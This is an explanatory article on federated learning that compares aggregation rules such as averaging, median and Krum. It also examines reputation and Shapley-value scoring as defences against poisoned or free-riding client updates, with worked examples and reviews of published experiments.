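# Contribution scores and reputation as defences in federated learning, across different aggregation rules

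## How federated learning combines updates, and how clients are scored

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many parties, without gathering the data in one place. Each party trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends back only the resulting change in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A central server merges the changes into the shared model, and the cycle repeats. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google proposed the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had mobile phones in mind, because the photographs and typed text on a phone are useful for training but often too private to upload. Zhang, Liu and colleagues describe later uses in *SoK* (2025), including word prediction in Google's Gboard keyboard, the personalisation of Apple's Siri and credit rating for small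 businesses at WeBank. Federated learning also suits hospitals, because privacy rules often keep them from pooling patient records.

Because participants' data stays private, the server's operator cannot check how a participant arrived at the update it sent. One defence replaces plain averaging with a formula that limits how much a few bad contributions can shift the result. Another tracks how useful each participant has been and trusts it more or less in later rounds. Some systems use both, but combining them is complicated because a measure of usefulness often depends on the formula that produced the model, and the formula's protection often depends on treating all participants alike.

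### One round of training

A participating party is usually called a client, and the change to the parameters that it sends in one round is its update. In the procedure of McMahan and colleagues, the server starts each round by choosing a random fraction of the clients and sending them the current parameters. Each chosen client makes several passes over its own data, adjusting the parameters by gradient descent (small steps that reduce the model's error), and returns the result. The server then applies an aggregation rule, the formula that combines the updates into one change to the shared model.

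The standard rule is federated averaging, or FedAvg. If client $i$ sends the update $u_i$ and trained on $m_i$ examples, and $m$ is the total over all clients in the round, the server computes

$$u = \sum_i \frac{m_i}{m}\, u_i .$$

McMahan and colleagues average the clients' new parameters rather than the changes, which gives the same result because the weights sum to one. Each client's weight is proportional to its number of examples, $m_i$, so a hospital with 9,000 images counts ten times as much as one with 900. The server does not verify $m_i$. In *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, an audit of eight aggregation rules on real hospital data, Malkani (2026) points out that attackers who inflate $m_i$ would break size-weighted rules sooner.

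The server can average updates without recording which client sent each one. McMahan and colleagues suggested that clients could send their updates through an anonymising network such as Tor. This anonymity isn't possible in any scheme that keeps a record for each client.

### What a malicious client can do

A malicious client sends something other than the honest result of its training, in order to do harm or gain an advantage. Researchers call such clients Byzantine, a term from distributed computing for components that may behave in any way.

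The crudest aim is to spoil the model. Zhang and colleagues describe clients that send random noise, and clients that train honestly but then reverse the sign of the update to move the model the wrong way. Subtler attackers keep their updates close to those of honest clients. In A Little Is Enough (ALIE), the attacker works out the mean and standard deviation of the honest updates for every parameter, then shifts each value only as far as the normal variation among those updates will hide. Other attackers use knowledge of the server's rule to search for the most harmful update the server will still accept.

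A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only on certain inputs. A client might add a small sticker to its pictures of stop signs and label them as speed limit signs. The finished model then reads ordinary signs correctly and fails only when the sticker is there. An attacker can multiply its update by roughly the number of participants so that averaging it with honest updates doesn't dilute the backdoor. Several attackers can also split the trigger, such as the sticker, and each teach the model one piece of it. A successful attack barely changes accuracy on ordinary test data, so a backdoor is hard to catch by measuring accuracy.

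Zhang and colleagues distinguish data poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the training examples and then trains normally, from model poisoning, in which the attacker manipulates the training or the update directly. Attackers mostly insert backdoors through the data and mostly try to wreck accuracy by manipulating updates.

A free-rider skips the training, sends a plausible update, and collects the finished model or a payment. A survey of threats by the REMINDER project lists free-riding alongside data and model poisoning. A lazy client could simply copy another client's update, which Zhang and colleagues class as an attack in its own right because it gives one client's data extra influence. Such a copy may do the model little harm, and a rule that looks for outliers would find nothing to reject. Free-riding is therefore one of the better reasons for scoring clients.

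### Six rules and one example

Suppose the model has a single parameter, and five clients with equally large datasets send the updates 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and −10. The first four updates come from honest clients and average 1.075. Federated averaging over all five gives −1.14, so the fifth client has reversed the direction of training.

No choice of fixed weights repairs this. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that if the server computes $\sum_i \lambda_i u_i$ with every $\lambda_i$ different from zero, one client that knows the other updates can force any result $U$ it likes. It sends

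$$u_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\Big(U - \sum_{i<n} \lambda_i u_i\Big).$$

With five equal weights, that means sending $5U - 4.3$. An attacker who preferred to freeze the model at zero would have sent −4.3.

Robust rules aim to limit what a minority can do. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed two that work on each parameter separately. The coordinate-wise median takes, for parameter $k$, the middle value of all the clients' entries:

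$$u[k] = \mathrm{median}(u_1[k], \dots, u_n[k]).$$

The trimmed mean discards a fraction $\beta$ of the entries at each end and averages the set $T_k$ of those that remain:

$$u[k] = \frac{1}{(1-2\beta)n} \sum_{i \in T_k} u_i[k].$$

In the example the median is 1.0. Dropping one value at each end ($\beta = 0.2$) leaves 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and their mean is also 1.0.

Yin and colleagues also worked out how much error remains under such protection. Let each of $n$ clients hold $N$ examples from the same source, and let a fraction $\alpha$ of the clients be malicious. For well-behaved (strongly convex) problems, ignoring logarithmic factors and the number of parameters, the error of the trimmed mean is of order $\alpha/\sqrt{N} + 1/\sqrt{nN}$, and no method can achieve a lower order. The median adds a term of order $1/N$, which matters when each client holds little data. These results depend heavily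 on the assumption that all clients sample the same source.

The geometric median treats each update as a whole vector and returns the point with the smallest total distance to all of them:

$$u = \arg\min_z \sum_i \lVert z - u_i \rVert .$$

The distances are not squared, because minimising squared distances would give the ordinary average again, with its weakness. The minimum generally has no closed formula, so the server approximates it step by step. For a single parameter, the geometric median equals the ordinary median, so the example again gives 1.0.

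Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, returns one client's update unchanged. The server assumes that at most $f$ clients are malicious and gives each client the score

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_i} \lVert u_i - u_j \rVert^2 ,$$

where $\mathcal{N}_i$ contains the $n-f-2$ other clients whose updates lie closest to $u_i$. The lowest score wins. Counting only near neighbours closes a loophole: if the sum ran over everyone, one attacker could send an enormous vector that drags the centre of all the updates far away, while an accomplice sent exactly that centre and won. With five clients and one assumed attacker, the sum covers two neighbours. The scores are 0.05 for the update 0.9, then 0.02 for 1.0, 0.05 for 1.1, 0.13 for 1.3 and about 240 for −10, so Krum outputs 1.0.

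Multi-Krum averages the $m$ updates with the lowest scores instead of keeping one. With $m = 4$ it returns 1.075 here, exactly the honest mean. How an implementation counts neighbours can affect Krum's output. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) defines the score over the $n-f$ nearest points including the client's own, which adds a third neighbour in this example and makes Krum return 1.1.

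Bareilles and colleagues gave the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust, nine years after its publication. They measure the robustness of a rule $F$ by the worst case of a ratio,

$$\kappa^* = \sup \frac{\lVert F(u_1,\dots,u_n) - \bar u_S \rVert^2}{\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} \lVert u_i - \bar u_S \rVert^2},$$

where $S$ is any group of $n-f$ clients that might be the honest ones and $\bar u_S$ is their mean. The numerator is the rule's squared error, and the denominator is the amount by which honest clients differ among themselves. No rule can push the ratio below $f/(n-2f)$. For 25 clients of whom six are malicious, their formulas put it at no more than about 8.5 for Krum and 5.5 for Multi-Krum with $m = 19$. The guarantee is relative, though: the more the honest clients disagree, the larger the error it permits. Clients whose datasets differ in content or size, which the literature calls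 non-IID and plain English would call uneven, disagree a lot.

### Why no single rule suffices

All five robust rules handle an update of −10 easily, so an attacker who knows the rules would not send it. If the attacker instead sends 0.95, which lies between two honest values, Krum gives this update a score of 0.005, against 0.0125 for the best honest client, and selects it. The damage is slight in one dimension, but shifts that each look ordinary can add up over millions of parameters.

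Zhang and colleagues tested the rules by running 15 attacks against 17 defences. They used two image datasets (the handwritten digits of MNIST and the small photographs of CIFAR-10), two training procedures, and data split both evenly and unevenly, for 2,040 settings in all. The table gives averages over the attacks, training procedures and data splits. "Attack success" is the share of manipulated test inputs that the model classified as the attacker intended, so lower is better.

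| Rule | MNIST accuracy under model poisoning (%) | CIFAR-10 accuracy under model poisoning (%) | MNIST attack success under data poisoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 62.4 | 57.2 | 76.7 |
| Median | 72.5 | 68.8 | 42.4 |
| Trimmed mean | 59.1 | 61.8 | 69.2 |
| Geometric median | 59.5 | 66.8 | 62.5 |
| Krum | 58.4 | 60.2 | 29.1 |
| Multi-Krum | 57.2 | 64.6 | 32.5 |

Of the six rules, the median was the best against model poisoning and Krum the best against data poisoning. On MNIST, four of the five robust rules did worse than plain averaging under model poisoning, despite their added complexity. These results are averages over very different attacks, so a rule that stops seven attacks but fails badly against an eighth can look mediocre. The average is still a reasonable measure for a server operator who does not know in advance which attack is coming.

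*LiBRA* (2026) also found Krum strong against poisoned data. It placed two attackers among the clients and counted the late rounds in which each rule admitted at least one. Krum and Multi-Krum admitted none in 90 rounds under each of four attacks. Bulyan, which uses Krum to pick candidates and then discards the extreme values of each parameter, admitted an attacker in 24 of 90 rounds when the backdoor's trigger was a single pixel.

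Uneven data weakens all of these defences. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on MNIST under model poisoning, with one local step per round, the median's accuracy fell from 91.9% with even data to 52.3% with uneven data. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) reports experiments in which six of 25 clients mounted six different attacks at once. Every rule lost accuracy as the data grew more uneven, and raising the number of attackers to twelve made all the robust rules perform worse.

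A robust rule can also do harm when nobody is attacking. Malkani trained a survival model on breast-cancer records from six regions, all of them honest. Krum selected the Canadian update, which was trained on 40 patients, 4.4 times as often as it would have if it had selected every region equally. The model's score for ranking patients by risk was 69.0 under Krum, compared with 82.0 under unweighted averaging. A robust rule can also make an attack more damaging. On heart-disease data from four hospitals, a mild version of ALIE reduced performance at the worst-served honest hospital by 0.3 points under unweighted averaging and by 9.5 points under the median.

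Having few clients further limits the choice of aggregation rule. Krum needs at least $2f+3$ clients to tolerate $f$ attackers, so four hospitals cannot use it against even one. With four hospitals, the trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest values is the same as the median.

### Scoring what a client contributes

A contribution score is a number for how much one client's update helped the shared model. One way to get it is to ask how the model would have turned out without that client. Let $v(S)$ be the quality of the model that the server builds from a group of clients $S$, for instance its accuracy on a validation set, which is data that the server or some other validator keeps for measurement. With $A$ for the set of all clients, the leave-one-out score of client $i$ is

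$$v(A) - v(A \setminus \{i\}).$$

Leave-one-out scoring is simple, but it breaks down when clients' contributions overlap. In an example with three clients, X and Y hold the same data, and either one or both together raise accuracy by 30 points. Z holds different data that adds 18 points whether or not the others take part, so all three together raise accuracy by 48 points. Removing only X leaves the gain at 48 because Y is still there, so X scores zero, and Y scores zero for the same reason. An operator who dropped both as useless would lose 30 points. Attackers can go unnoticed in the same way. If either of two accomplices can do all the damage alone, removing one changes nothing, so both score zero rather than negative.

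The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the gains of a coalition, avoids this by considering every group that a client could join:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq A \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The fraction looks forbidding but has a plain meaning. Let the clients arrive one at a time, credit each with the improvement at its arrival, and average over all possible orders. For the three clients there are six:

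| Order of arrival | Credit to X | Credit to Y | Credit to Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, Y, Z | 30 | 0 | 18 |
| X, Z, Y | 30 | 0 | 18 |
| Y, X, Z | 0 | 30 | 18 |
| Y, Z, X | 0 | 30 | 18 |
| Z, X, Y | 30 | 0 | 18 |
| Z, Y, X | 0 | 30 | 18 |
| Average | 15 | 15 | 18 |

The credits add up to 48, the whole gain, and the twins share the credit for what they jointly provide. To calculate these credits exactly, the server would have to build and test a model for every possible group of clients. Three clients form eight groups, counting the empty one, while twenty form more than a million. Practical systems therefore sample a limited number of orders or groups.

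Leave-one-out and the Shapley value are both marginal scores, meaning they measure the change in model quality when a client joins or leaves. Both depend on the aggregation rule, because $v(S)$ is the quality of the model that the rule produces from a group of clients $S$. Malkani's hospital runs had a different purpose, but they in effect include a leave-one-out score for the Cleveland hospital. Leaving it out lowered model quality by 8.2 points under unweighted averaging and by 19.1 under the median. Krum needs five clients to guard against one attacker, so $v(S)$ has no proper value for groups of one to four, and anyone computing a Shapley value under Krum must choose a convention for those groups.

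Similarity scores are much cheaper. They compare the direction of a client's update with that of a reference update $r$, usually by the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u_i, r) = \frac{\langle u_i, r\rangle}{\lVert u_i\rVert\,\lVert r\rVert}.$$

The cosine is 1 for updates in the same direction, 0 for updates at right angles and −1 for updates in opposite directions. FLTrust, one of the seventeen defences in the benchmark, compares each client's update with one that the server computes by training on its own small, clean dataset. It sets negative cosines to zero, rescales every client's update to the length of the server's, and averages the updates with the cosines as weights. A client that reverses the sign of its update gets weight zero, and one that multiplies its update by a hundred gains no extra influence. FLTrust had the best average in the benchmark on all three measures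 in the table above, with 92.0% and 72.0% accuracy under model poisoning and 18.8% attack success under data poisoning. However, unlike the other rules, it had clean data resembling the clients' own, and many federations use federated learning because the server has no such data.

FoolsGold, another defence in the benchmark, instead gives less weight to clients that are too similar. It adds up each client's updates over many rounds and compares the totals between clients. It assumes that an attacker using many false identities will send similar updates from each. Under data poisoning on MNIST, FoolsGold averaged 49.9% accuracy, compared with 89.6% for plain averaging. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to settings that do not carry over from one dataset to another.

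### From scores to reputation

A score for a single round is noisy. A reputation accumulates a client's scores over rounds, and the common way to do this is a running average:

$$R_i(t) = \gamma R_i(t-1) + (1-\gamma)\, s_i(t).$$

Here $s_i(t)$ is the score of client $i$ in round $t$, this time with higher scores for better work, and $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. A score from $k$ rounds ago has weight $(1-\gamma)\gamma^k$, which shrinks as the score ages but never reaches zero.

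A lower $\gamma$ makes reputation fall faster when a client turns malicious, but it also penalises honest clients more for a single bad round. Suppose a client with a reputation of 1 turns malicious and scores 0 in every round from then on. Its reputation takes seven rounds to fall below one half with $\gamma = 0.9$, but only two with $\gamma = 0.5$. However, with $\gamma = 0.5$, an honest client with a reputation of 1 loses half of it if it scores 0 by chance in one round. The starting value also affects how clients behave. If newcomers start at 0.5, a client whose reputation has fallen to 0.1 has an incentive to leave and register under another name.

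A running average smooths out random error but does not correct a score that is wrong in the same direction every time. In Malkani's heart-disease runs, the Swiss hospital, with 30 training patients, sent the most unusual updates. It was honest throughout, but under the median it had about half the influence of an equal share. A score that penalised distance from the majority would mark such a hospital down round after round, so its reputation would settle at a low value.

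### Where a reputation can act

The server can use reputation most directly to choose clients, either by inviting those with high reputations more often or by excluding those below a threshold. This works with any aggregation rule because selection happens before aggregation, but it changes the number of clients in the aggregation. If the server excludes one honest client from a group of five, Krum no longer has enough participants to guard against a single attacker.

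Reputation can also replace dataset size as the weight in federated averaging. A third option is to shrink, clip or discard updates from clients with low reputation before aggregation. Shrinking can do harm under a distance-based rule such as Krum, since it may remove much of the distance that Krum would have used to detect a large malicious update. Finally, reputation can determine clients' rewards, either money or access to a better model. These rewards don't affect the current round's aggregation, but they give every client a motive to raise its score.

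*Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening for Robust Semi-Decentralized Federated Learning under Label-Flipping Attacks* (2026) shows how an experiment can separate several of these uses. Ten of its 50 clients falsify their labels by shifting each class to the next. One variant of the defence weights updates by the current round's score alone, another by a trust value that carries over between rounds. The full version also screens updates and then applies a trust-weighted trimmed mean. The experimenters deliberately did not use trust to select clients, so that differences in the results could not come from different participants. A reputation layer is a component that keeps reputations and passes them to selection, weighting or payment, separately from the aggregation rule. How separate it can be depends on the answers to three questions.

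A client's score can depend on the aggregation rule. This happens in the example with −10 if the similarity score compares each client's update with the server's own combined update. Averaging gives a combined update of −1.14, so the malicious client scores 1 and the four honest clients score −1. The median gives 1.0, which reverses every score. If the reference had come from clean data on the server, the scores for that round would have been the same under both rules.

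How a reputation score can be used depends on the aggregation rule. Federated averaging already weights each client's update, so the score can be included in those weights. Krum returns a single update and has no weights, so the score must either be applied before Krum runs or change how Krum selects.

Weighting clients by their scores can weaken an aggregation rule's protection. The median resists a minority of malicious clients because each client counts once. With weights, the limit applies to shares of the total weight, so a single malicious client that has earned more than half of the reputation can determine the result.

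## Reputation as a weight in federated averaging: RFFL and FLARE

Federated averaging is the simplest rule to combine with reputation weights, because it has no built-in protection that the weights could weaken. Other systems use a Shapley value as the weight, and some robust rules also accept weights. It is hard to tell how much protection the weights add, because most of these systems also limit the length of each update.

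### RFFL: scoring clients against their own average

An early design is RFFL (Robust and Fair Federated Learning), which Xu and Lyu proposed in *A Reputation Mechanism Is All You Need* (2021). They wanted one number both to keep attackers out and to reward clients fairly, without a validation set. In each round the server computes

$$u = \sum_i R_i(t-1)\; c\,\frac{u_i}{\lVert u_i \rVert},$$

where the sum runs over the clients still in training and $c$ is a fixed length. Every update therefore enters the sum at the same length, and dataset size plays no part. The server then scores each client by the cosine between its update and the combined update $u$, and adds the score to a running average that keeps 95% of the old reputation. With $N$ clients, anyone whose reputation drops below $1/(3N)$, a third of an equal share, leaves for good. The reward is a better model: the server returns only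 the largest entries of $u$, and clients with higher reputations receive more of them.

In the example with updates of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and −10, rescaling to length 1 turns them into 1, 1, 1, 1 and −1. If all five clients start with a reputation of 0.2, the combined update is 0.6, so the honest clients score 1 and the attacker scores −1. The attacker's reputation falls below the threshold of 1/15 within three rounds. Plain averaging produced the opposite scores. The rescaling explains the difference, since all reputations are equal in the first round.

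However, the method is circular because the server judges clients against an average of their own updates, weighted by the reputations it is about to revise. If three of the five clients send −1, the combined update is −0.2, and the server removes the two honest clients. A minority of attackers can also benefit from this circularity when honest clients disagree. Suppose eight honest updates are orthogonal to one another, and two attackers send identical updates orthogonal to all eight. With equal weights, each attacker scores $2/\sqrt{12} \approx 0.58$ and each honest client $1/\sqrt{12} \approx 0.29$. The attackers' lead then grows because their higher reputation gives them more weight in the next combined update. Real updates are rarely this far apart, but uneven data across clients brings them closer to this case.

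Xu and Lyu tested RFFL on MNIST with ten honest clients and either two or eleven malicious ones. When two attackers multiplied their updates by −100, the honest clients finished with 92–94% accuracy, against 10% under plain averaging, which is no better than guessing among ten digits. RFFL's rescaling removes the factor of 100 and leaves only the change of sign. RFFL did worse than plain averaging against attacks that did not rely on oversized updates. With two clients that labelled 1s as 7s, the best accuracy was 93.4% under RFFL and 96.8% under plain averaging. With two free-riders that sent random numbers, it was 91–94% under RFFL and 97% under plain averaging, although RFFL removed the free-riders within five rounds.

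The comparison with robust rules is hard to trust. The median reached only 1% accuracy against free-riders, far below random guessing, which suggests a fault in the implementation. Multi-Krum reached 10% against the two attackers that multiplied their updates by −100. Xu and Lyu attribute this to its reliance on the mean of the updates, but Krum as Blanchard and colleagues defined it compares each update with its nearest neighbours and should easily reject such updates.

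With eleven label-flippers against ten honest clients, RFFL's server expelled the honest clients and kept the attackers, as Xu and Lyu found when they examined the reputations. RFFL still appeared to hold up, at 93.5% accuracy, because the expelled clients went on training alone and no longer received anything from the attackers. A client training alone on this data reaches about 91%.

Later tests of a related method, CGSV, point to the same conclusion. Xu helped to design CGSV, which also compares clients with the aggregate. *Fairness-Aware Federated Learning with Trajectory Shapley Value* (2026) reports that on CIFAR-10, with 20% of clients training on corrupted labels, CGSV's accuracy fluctuated and fell near the end of 500 rounds, while plain averaging kept improving. With 50% malicious clients, both improved little after the early rounds.

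### FLARE: three signals and a moving threshold

*FLARE* (Younesi, Kiss and colleagues, 2025) avoids part of this circularity by scoring clients on three signals, none of which uses the reputation-weighted result. Given the same updates, replacing the average with another rule would not change the three scores, but it would produce a different model and therefore different updates in the next round.

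The first signal is consistency. The server compares a client's update with a moving average $\bar u_i$ of that client's own earlier updates:

$$a_i(t) = 0.7\,a_i(t-1) + 0.3\cos\big(u_i(t), \bar u_i(t-1)\big).$$

A client that turns malicious halfway through training loses points, but one that attacks in the same direction from the first round loses none because it is perfectly consistent. Younesi and colleagues say in their discussion of the results that this signal tracks each client's effect on held-out performance, but the formula does not measure that effect.

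The second signal looks for outliers. The server measures how far each update lies from the round's mean $\mu$, in units of the spread $\sigma$ of each parameter:

$$d_i = \sqrt{\sum_k \frac{(u_i[k]-\mu[k])^2}{\sigma[k]^2}}.$$

The score is 1 up to a distance of 2.5 and decays exponentially beyond it. If the server computes both the mean and the spread from the current round, an attacker's update inflates the spread used to measure its own distance. In the five-client example, the update of −10 lies at a distance of 2.0, and even a far more extreme update would not get beyond 2, so the attacker keeps a score of 1. Models with many parameters raise a different problem, because the squared distances then average to the number of parameters. The CIFAR-10 model has 11.2 million parameters, so a typical honest distance would be over 3,000. A threshold of 2.5 makes sense only with some rescaling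 that the formula leaves out.

The third signal measures reliability. The share of recent rounds in which the client took part makes up 70% of it, and the rest depends on how steady the client's response times are. This may catch a client that rarely takes part, but a malicious client on a good connection scores well.

The server combines the signals into one reputation $R_i$ and adjusts each signal's weight during training. A signal gets more weight if it varies between clients and separates those the server already trusts from those it suspects. This reintroduces a weaker form of the circularity, because past verdicts influence the weights. Hand-set factors favour the outlier signal early in training and the consistency signal later.

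A threshold $\Theta$ then decides who takes part:

$$\Theta = 0.5 + 0.4\,(\text{convergence}) - 0.5\,(\text{share of suspicious clients}).$$

The server excludes clients whose reputation is below $\Theta/2$. This threshold rises as the model stabilises and falls when many clients look suspicious, so that the server doesn't exclude honest clients during an attack. However, conspicuous accomplices can use this to lower the threshold for a subtler attacker. After each round, clients above $\Theta/2$ gain 0.05 reputation and the others lose 0.15, so it takes three good rounds to make up for a bad one. In the published pseudocode, a newly computed reputation replaces this value once the server selects the client again, so the penalty mainly affects selection.

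The average itself (equation 8 of the paper) adds the following change to the model:

$$u = \frac{\sum_i R_i\, m_i\, u_i}{\sum_i R_i\, m_i}.$$

Here $m_i$ is again the client's unverified number of examples. A client with a reputation of 0.1 that claims ten times its true number of examples recovers the influence it had lost. Before averaging, the server shortens long updates (equation 9):

$$\tilde u_i = u_i \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert u_i\rVert}\right),$$

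with $C$ equal to the median length of the round's updates. This is called clipping. It keeps the direction of an update and limits its length.

### Why a small weight is not enough

Suppose the reputation system has worked almost perfectly, giving the four honest clients in the example weight 1 and the attacker weight 0.01. The table compares the averages with and without FLARE's clipping. The median update length is 1.1, so clipping turns the honest update of 1.3 into 1.1 and the attacker's update into −1.1.

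| Method | Attacker sends −10 | Attacker sends −1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | −1.14 | −199.14 |
| Attacker's weight 0.01 | 1.05 | −1.42 |
| Equal weights and clipping | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Attacker's weight 0.01 and clipping | 1.02 | 1.02 |

The low weight limits the damage from an update of −10 but not from one of −1,000. The theorem of Blanchard and colleagues applies here too, so a client with a hundredth of the usual weight only has to send an update a hundred times as long to have the same effect. To freeze the model at zero, this attacker would send −430. Blanchard and colleagues note that a weight of exactly zero would stop the attack, but the server would first have to know which client to exclude. FLARE's threshold gives some clients zero weight, but an attacker just above it still has as much control as before unless the server also clips updates.

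Clipping limits how far malicious clients can move the average. If they hold a share $\rho$ of the total weight and no update is longer than $C$, they can move it by at most $2\rho C$ from the honest clients' average. With clipping in place, reputation helps by reducing $\rho$, and in the example it raises the result from 0.60 to 1.02. However, clipping at the median length shortens about half of the updates even when every client is honest.

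In FLARE's pseudocode, the server clips the updates. In the version with added privacy, each client clips its own update and adds random noise before sending it. The averaging formula does not clip the updates again, so a malicious client could skip the clipping.

Similar systems differ on whether to clip updates. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Framework with Post-Quantum Secure Aggregation* (2026) uses the same average as FLARE and clips updates at twice the median length, explicitly to guard against high-reputation clients. Jia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenCLAW-Nexus*, also multiply reputation by dataset size, but their algorithm doesn't clip the submitted updates. They judge clients on a public validation set, which gives them a reference outside the aggregate, and report 72.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 20% malicious participants. They expect attackers' reputations to approach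 zero, so that the result approaches an average over honest clients only. By their formula, a newcomer that fails 50 evaluations in a row still has a reputation of about 0.004. If honest clients have reputations near 1, the newcomer could match their influence by sending an update about 240 times as long as theirs.

### What the FLARE experiments separate

Younesi and colleagues simulated 100 clients for 200 rounds, with ten taking part in each round. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), and repeated every configuration five times. They compared FLARE with seven methods, including plain averaging, Krum, the trimmed mean, FLTrust and RepuNet, another reputation system.

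The experiments used six attacks. In four of them, clients falsified labels, sent random noise, multiplied their updates by 2 to 10, or behaved honestly 70% of the time and attacked otherwise. The other two were ALIE and a new attack, Statistical Mimicry, in which the attacker blends its honest update with a synthetic one and adds a small drift in a constant direction. The table gives accuracy with 20% malicious clients. Its last two columns come from ablations, which are runs with one component removed. "Soft exclusion" means using graded weights instead of accepting or rejecting outright.

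| Attack | MNIST (%) | SVHN (%) | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-10 without clipping (%) | CIFAR-10 without soft exclusion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False labels | 91.7 | 83.7 | 87.5 | 83.8 | 79.8 |
| Random noise | 90.6 | 86.3 | 88.6 | 84.0 | 79.9 |
| Scaling | 91.9 | 85.5 | 89.4 | 81.5 | 78.0 |
| Intermittent attack | 92.5 | 83.7 | 87.0 | 81.7 | 76.1 |
| ALIE | 86.3 | 22.6 | 29.3 | 18.3 | 13.1 |
| Statistical Mimicry | 82.6 | 51.1 | 71.5 | 69.1 | 64.3 |

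FLARE did well against the four simpler attacks, and its accuracy declined slowly as the share of malicious clients rose. Under random noise on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 92.2% with 5% malicious clients to 85.1% with 30%. ALIE defeated FLARE on both harder datasets. This fits FLARE's design, because ALIE's updates have ordinary lengths and lie within the normal spread, so neither clipping nor the outlier signal does much against them.

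FLARE's ablations do not separate the effect of reputation from that of clipping. Removing clipping lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average and by 7.9 under the scaling attack on CIFAR-10. Removing soft exclusion lowered it by 8.4 on average, so each component helps when the others are present. But Younesi and colleagues report no run with clipping and equal weights, which would show how much of FLARE's accuracy a server could get without keeping reputations. The scaling attack also used factors of at most ten, whereas a client with a weight of 0.01 becomes dangerous at factors in the hundreds, so the finding that clipping matters less than soft exclusion may not hold under a stronger attack.

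Younesi and colleagues report detection results as F1 scores, which combine the share of accusations that are correct with the share of attackers caught. On MNIST, they put FLARE's score roughly 15–30% above that of the best alternative. They also list F1 scores after 200 rounds for all three datasets, but these probably measure how well the model classified images. The list includes a score of 0.958 on MNIST with no attack, when there were no attackers to detect, and the scores under ALIE (0.863, 0.226 and 0.293) are identical to the model's accuracy.

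### Filtering before weighting

A server can also repair suspicious updates before weighting them by reputation. *Securing Federated Sensitive Topic Classification against Poisoning Attacks* (Chu, Garcia-Recuero and colleagues, 2022) does this for a browser extension that warns users when a page concerns health, religion or another sensitive subject. For each parameter, the server fits a robust line through the clients' sorted values and replaces any value too far from the line with the median. A client's reputation depends on how many of its values the server accepted and how many it replaced, with replacements counting more heavily. The server then averages the repaired updates, weighted by reputation. Because the repair replaces extreme values, an attacker with a low weight can't compensate by sending an enormous update.

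In simulations with ten clients, three of them malicious, the method was at least 1.4 points more accurate than every alternative under false labels and at least 3.5 points more accurate under a backdoor attack. One alternative used the same kind of line-fitting without memory of earlier rounds, so this comparison comes closer than FLARE's ablations to showing what reputation adds. However, the server rescales reputations so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, which gives the lowest-ranked client no influence even if every client is honest.

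Chu and colleagues also recruited 50 people to label pages about COVID-19. The resulting model classified 80.36% of the test pages correctly, compared with 53.13% for a central classifier whose training data predated the pandemic. The volunteers often disagreed about what counts as sensitive, but none was an attacker. The trial is therefore evidence that the method copes with honest disagreement, while the evidence that it resists attacks comes from the simulations.

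Sheikhi, Kostakos and Loven (2025), in *Hybrid Reputation Aggregation*, combined the two ideas for detecting attacks on 5G networks. Their server computes the geometric median of the clients' models and gives each client a trust factor based on its distance from that median. The factor is 1 up to a distance of 3 and falls to 0 at 7. The server multiplies it by a reputation built from past factors and uses the product as the client's weight in the average. The geometric median ignores reputation, whereas in RFFL a client's reputation influences the reference that clients are compared with.

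Sheikhi and colleagues tested the parts separately with ten clients, seven of them malicious. The full method reached 98.66% accuracy, the distance filter alone 84.77% and reputation alone 78.52%. Both parts contributed, but the result depends heavily on the filter's settings. Raising the outer cutoff from 7 to 20 reduced accuracy to 72.60%. Sheikhi and colleagues attribute this drop to the exclusion of too many honest clients, but a higher cutoff excludes fewer updates, so it more likely let the attackers in. The filter's reference, a geometric median, is safe only while attackers are a minority. Seven attackers who agreed on one false model could have moved the reference to any point they chose, so the attacks in this test must have been weaker.

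## Shapley values as a filter and a weight: FedSV and Secure-CHG

RFFL and the outlier signal in FLARE compare clients with one another. With a marginal score, the server can instead test the model from each group of clients on data that no client controls. A client that lowers the measured quality gets a low or negative score, and the server then reduces its weight or leaves it out.

*A Principled Approach to Data Valuation for Federated Learning* (Wang, Rausch and colleagues, 2020) avoids training a separate model for every group of clients by working one round at a time. The server applies a group's combined updates to the current shared model, tests the result, and divides the round's gain among that round's clients. It already has the updates, so the clients do no extra work. A client's total is the sum of its values over all rounds.

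Suppose a model with one parameter starts at 0, the best value is 1, and quality is the reduction in squared error. Two honest clients send 1 and an attacker sends −1. If the server averages each group's updates, the honest clients get a Shapley value of 1.02 each and the attacker gets −1.48. With one honest client and two attackers, the honest client gets 2.07 and the attackers get −1.43 each. The attackers' scores are still negative when they are in the majority, whereas comparing each update with the average of the clients' updates would favour them.

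Huang, Talbi and colleagues (2020), in *An Exploratory Analysis on Users' Contributions in Federated Learning*, tried this with four clients on CIFAR-10, of whom up to three falsified between 10% and 100% of their labels, the only attack tested. Shapley values separated the attackers more clearly than leave-one-out scores did, and also outperformed a reputation score that recorded only whether a client's presence had raised accuracy in each of five periods.

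### FedSV: excluding the lower cluster

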